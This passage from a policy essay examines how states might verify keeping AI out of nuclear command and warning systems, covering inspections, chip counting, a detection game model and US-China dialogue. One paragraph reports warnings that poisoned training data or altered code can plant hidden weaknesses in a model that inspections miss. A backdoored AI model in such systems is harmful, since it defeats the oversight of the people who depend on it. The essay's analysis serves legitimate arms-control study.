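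Staff also bring AI in themselves. Samsung restricted chatbots in 2023 after engineers pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT. That autumn the US Space Force, which operates missile warning satellites, temporarily barred its people from using web-based AI tools on government computers. Hundreds of them were already using one such service. Neither case shows AI entering a control loop, but both show that organizations often restrict AI tools only after staff have started using them. An air gap around a control room also doesn't prevent an engineer from using AI on a phone to look up a fault code.

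AI-written code is the hardest of these to police. The finished program contains no trace of AI reliable enough to enforce a rule, so an inspector has to check the place where people write the code. The developer could give its programmers computers without AI tools and log every change. But their program will also rely on an operating system, a compiler and libraries from elsewhere, and AI has probably helped to write recent versions of some of these. An inspector could confidently certify little except software that nobody has changed since before 2021, when coding assistants first became widely available, and few operators would want to run such software unpatched.

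People can also start using an AI tool for a job it wasn't approved for. The Federation of American Scientists calls this function creep and wants barriers that stop a support tool from moving towards nuclear decisions without new review, testing and authorisation. For example, a model might begin by sorting satellite images for analysts, then rank them by urgency, and end up determining which ones a commander sees in a crisis. An inventory would list the same program throughout, so reviewers would have to look at how people use it. This is a good reason to include such tools in fail-safe reviews.

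Deliberate tampering makes verification harder because someone is trying to defeat the inspection. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that altered code or poisoned training data can plant hidden weaknesses in a model, and that these weaknesses may spread unnoticed because large models are hard to examine. An inventory could correctly record that a government had approved the model and still miss the weakness.

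### Why missile counting doesn't carry over

The New START treaty between the United States and Russia allowed up to 18 inspections a year at each side's bases. It expired in February 2026 without a successor, as Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes. The treaty's methods suited missiles, which are large, take years to build and carry identifying numbers. They would suit AI models less well, because technicians could delete a model before the inspectors arrived and copy it back within minutes of their leaving.

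Nuclear material is also easier to define than AI. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, in a paper for the Federation of American Scientists, writes that only two isotopes are suitable for the cores of nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency can therefore define how much enriched uranium or plutonium is significant and account for the material. Panda finds no comparable measure for AI, because a model's danger depends on its data, training methods and design as well as computing power.

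Secrecy is the other obstacle, because an inspector who learned which computers process missile warnings would also learn which ones to attack. According to Su and colleagues, the term nuclear command (NC3) also has a much narrower meaning in China than in the United States, referring mainly to software for command systems. Sheena Greitens said it was "really hard to verify any use of AI in nuclear command and control" while interviewing a former Pentagon official for the Strauss Center's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*.

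Some researchers are more hopeful. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the field, cites Baker's argument that checks on AI could become manageable if they focused on chips, which inspectors can count. Counting chips is a promising way to limit the training of very large models, but it helps much less with exclusion. A model that judges radar tracks might run on a single server in a bunker, and no chip count would reveal it.

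The same review describes a proposal by Hickey that may fit exclusion better. Drawing on the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Hickey suggests making permitted and restricted AI systems easy to tell apart by technical means. Under that treaty, inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish a permitted Soviet missile with one warhead from a similar banned one with three. A comparable approach would build one missile warning channel from simple, fixed circuits that can't run a modern model. Inspectors could then examine a sample of the hardware without reading secret data. The host could still show one machine and use another, and no nuclear-armed state has offered such an arrangement.

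Perry World House argues that people overstate the obstacles. Militaries adopt AI slowly, so an agreement reached now would remain relevant for years. AI is also largely commercial, so the standards for testing it are already partly public and easier to cite in a treaty. Although neither point would let outsiders inspect a bunker, slow adoption does make cheating easier to detect. A military that secretly added AI to its warning centres would have to train officers, rewrite manuals, sign contracts and hold exercises, and the people and documents involved in each step might reveal the change.

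### How often a cheater has to be caught

Imperfect checks may be enough if the rivals care about the future. Suppose two states play the earlier prisoner's dilemma every year. Each gets 3 if both keep AI out and 1 if both adopt it, while a state that adopts it alone gets 4. Each state keeps AI out until it catches the other cheating, and then adopts AI for good.

Cheating for one year gains 1. A state that its rival catches will then get 1 instead of 3 in every later year, a loss of 2 a year. Let $\delta$ be the value a state puts on next year's result compared with this year's. The future loss is then worth $2\delta + 2\delta^2 + \dots = 2\delta/(1-\delta)$. If $d$ is the chance that the rival catches a cheat in a given year, cheating doesn't pay when

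$$d \times \frac{2\delta}{1-\delta} \ge 1 \;\Rightarrow\; d \ge \frac{1-\delta}{2\delta}$$

| Value of next year compared with this year ($\delta$) | Yearly chance of detection needed ($d$) |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.5% |
| 0.9 | 6% |
| 0.7 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| Below 0.33 | No check is good enough |

With $\delta$ at 0.9, a cheater would gain nothing even if cheating went undetected for about 18 years on average. Spies, defectors and leaked contracts might create that much risk of discovery without any formal inspection. A leader who expects to lose power or fight a war within a year or two is closer to the 0.5 row, and would be deterred only if cheating were discovered within two years on average.

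The model leaves out several things that make exclusion harder to sustain. The most important is that adopting AI alone may be worth more than the model assumes. If it were worth 10 instead of 4, a state with $\delta = 0.9$ would gain 7 by cheating, and the chance of detection would have to be at least 39% to deter it. The model also assumes that the other side can still respond, but it may not be able to if the cheater gains a decisive advantage.

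False accusations also raise the required chance of detection, by $1.5f$ if $f$ is the chance each year that a mistaken report ends an honest arrangement. With $f$ at 5% and $\delta$ at 0.9, the required chance rises from 6% to 13%, and an honest arrangement would last only 20 years on average. Vague rules make mistaken reports likely. For example, one government might regard an old statistical filter in a radar as permitted software while its rival counts it as AI.

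In a stag hunt, which is probably the right game for the launch decision, checks matter mainly for building trust. Suppose a state that needs to be more than 50% sure of its rival is only 40% sure. A check that would expose half of all cheats finds nothing. Its confidence should rise to

$$\frac{0.4}{0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.5} \approx 57\%$$

which is enough to change its choice.

### What governments could show each other

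The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but not about inspections. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) describes what followed the meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026. In its account, the United States announced a dialogue on "super intelligence", with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. China said in its account that AI must stay under human control. Neither the dialogue nor the channel comes with verification or enforcement, so Lonergan treats them as confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary steps that reduce secrecy and help rivals communicate, and not as arms control.

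Two researchers who take part in a long-running unofficial dialogue published more specific ideas earlier that month, in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) reports that Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to have authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes red lines against AI that, on its own, decides to use nuclear weapons or attacks nuclear command systems. Jiang also wants a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

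A rule on cyberattacks is partly checkable, because the victim may find the malware. The victim still couldn't tell whether a person had ordered the attack. A hotline might help with that, but Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins doubts the value of the existing military hotline. Chinese officials refused to take American calls about the spy balloon in February 2023, and Freeman says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the leadership has agreed on a response. That can take days, whereas an exchange between automated cyber systems could be over in minutes.

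Shared definitions would at least let each side know what to look for. Su and colleagues argue that without working definitions, accountability and technical benchmarks, a promise of human control "may not offer meaningful safeguards". Experts have made a start with two parallel glossaries, one American and one Chinese, which include Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*. The glossaries help each side understand the other but don't commit them to the same meaning. Official wording also changes. SIPRI (2026) notes that China's 2025 white paper went back to human control of "relevant weapon systems", a broader phrase than the one on nuclear decisions that Xi had endorsed a year earlier.

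In a chapter of *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University calls a complete ban on AI in NC3 unrealistic and expects little openness about nuclear systems in the near term. Sun suggests dividing nuclear operations into steps, from deployment to decision, and looking for red lines at each step that both sides could accept. Stokes (2025), of the Center for a New American Security, wants the two leaders to have their governments work out how to implement and verify the human control pledge. Even perfect verification of the pledge as now worded would establish only who makes the decision.

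Su and colleagues suggest that governments also publish declarations of how they use AI in their nuclear forces. A declaration is not proof by itself, but it gives intelligence agencies and legislators a specific claim to test. They also propose rules of conduct modelled on a 1972 US-Soviet agreement on encounters between the two countries' ships and aircraft. These rules would cover only behaviour that the other side can see, such as how an uncrewed submarine acts near a crewed one.

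A government could also demonstrate its procedures. At the end of 1999, Russian officers sat beside Americans in Colorado and watched missile warning data, in case the Year 2000 computer bug caused a false alarm. On a similar visit today, observers could see that a human officer compares two sources before reporting an attack. They couldn't tell whether either source had passed through AI, or whether the officer would do the same in a real crisis.

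### What a pledge can do without inspection

Supporters of pledges reply that a promise can change behaviour even if no outsider checks it. Once a president has endorsed human control, planners can write it into the requirements for new equipment, officials can keep funding officers in warning centres, and instructors can keep teaching them to assess an attack by hand. These arrangements take years to build and would take time to dismantle. Congress also wrote the need for "positive human actions" into its statement of policy a few weeks after the Biden–Xi meeting, though the pledge may have contributed little to this, since similar wording had been in American policy since 2022.

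A pledge works this way only in a country where officials, courts or legislators can hold the government to it, so one side may be more constrained than the other. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) acknowledges this worry and China's "poor record" on earlier commitments, including a 2015 deal on cybersecurity. It answers that talks can convey firm messages and that the United States would give up little by promoting the military AI policy it already has. But a broken promise about a state's own warning system would be harder to detect than violations of the 2015 deal were. When commercial hacking resumed after that deal, American companies could find the intruders in their own networks, whereas no foreign victim would notice the breach of a promise about a warning system until a crisis.

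A ban without inspections can be broken in secret for years. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections, and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. An anthrax outbreak near a Soviet military laboratory in 1979 raised suspicions, but Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when a scientist defected in 1989, 14 years after the treaty took effect. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons and did not start making them again. It had decided before the treaty that they were of little military use, so Soviet cheating gave it no strong reason to resume.
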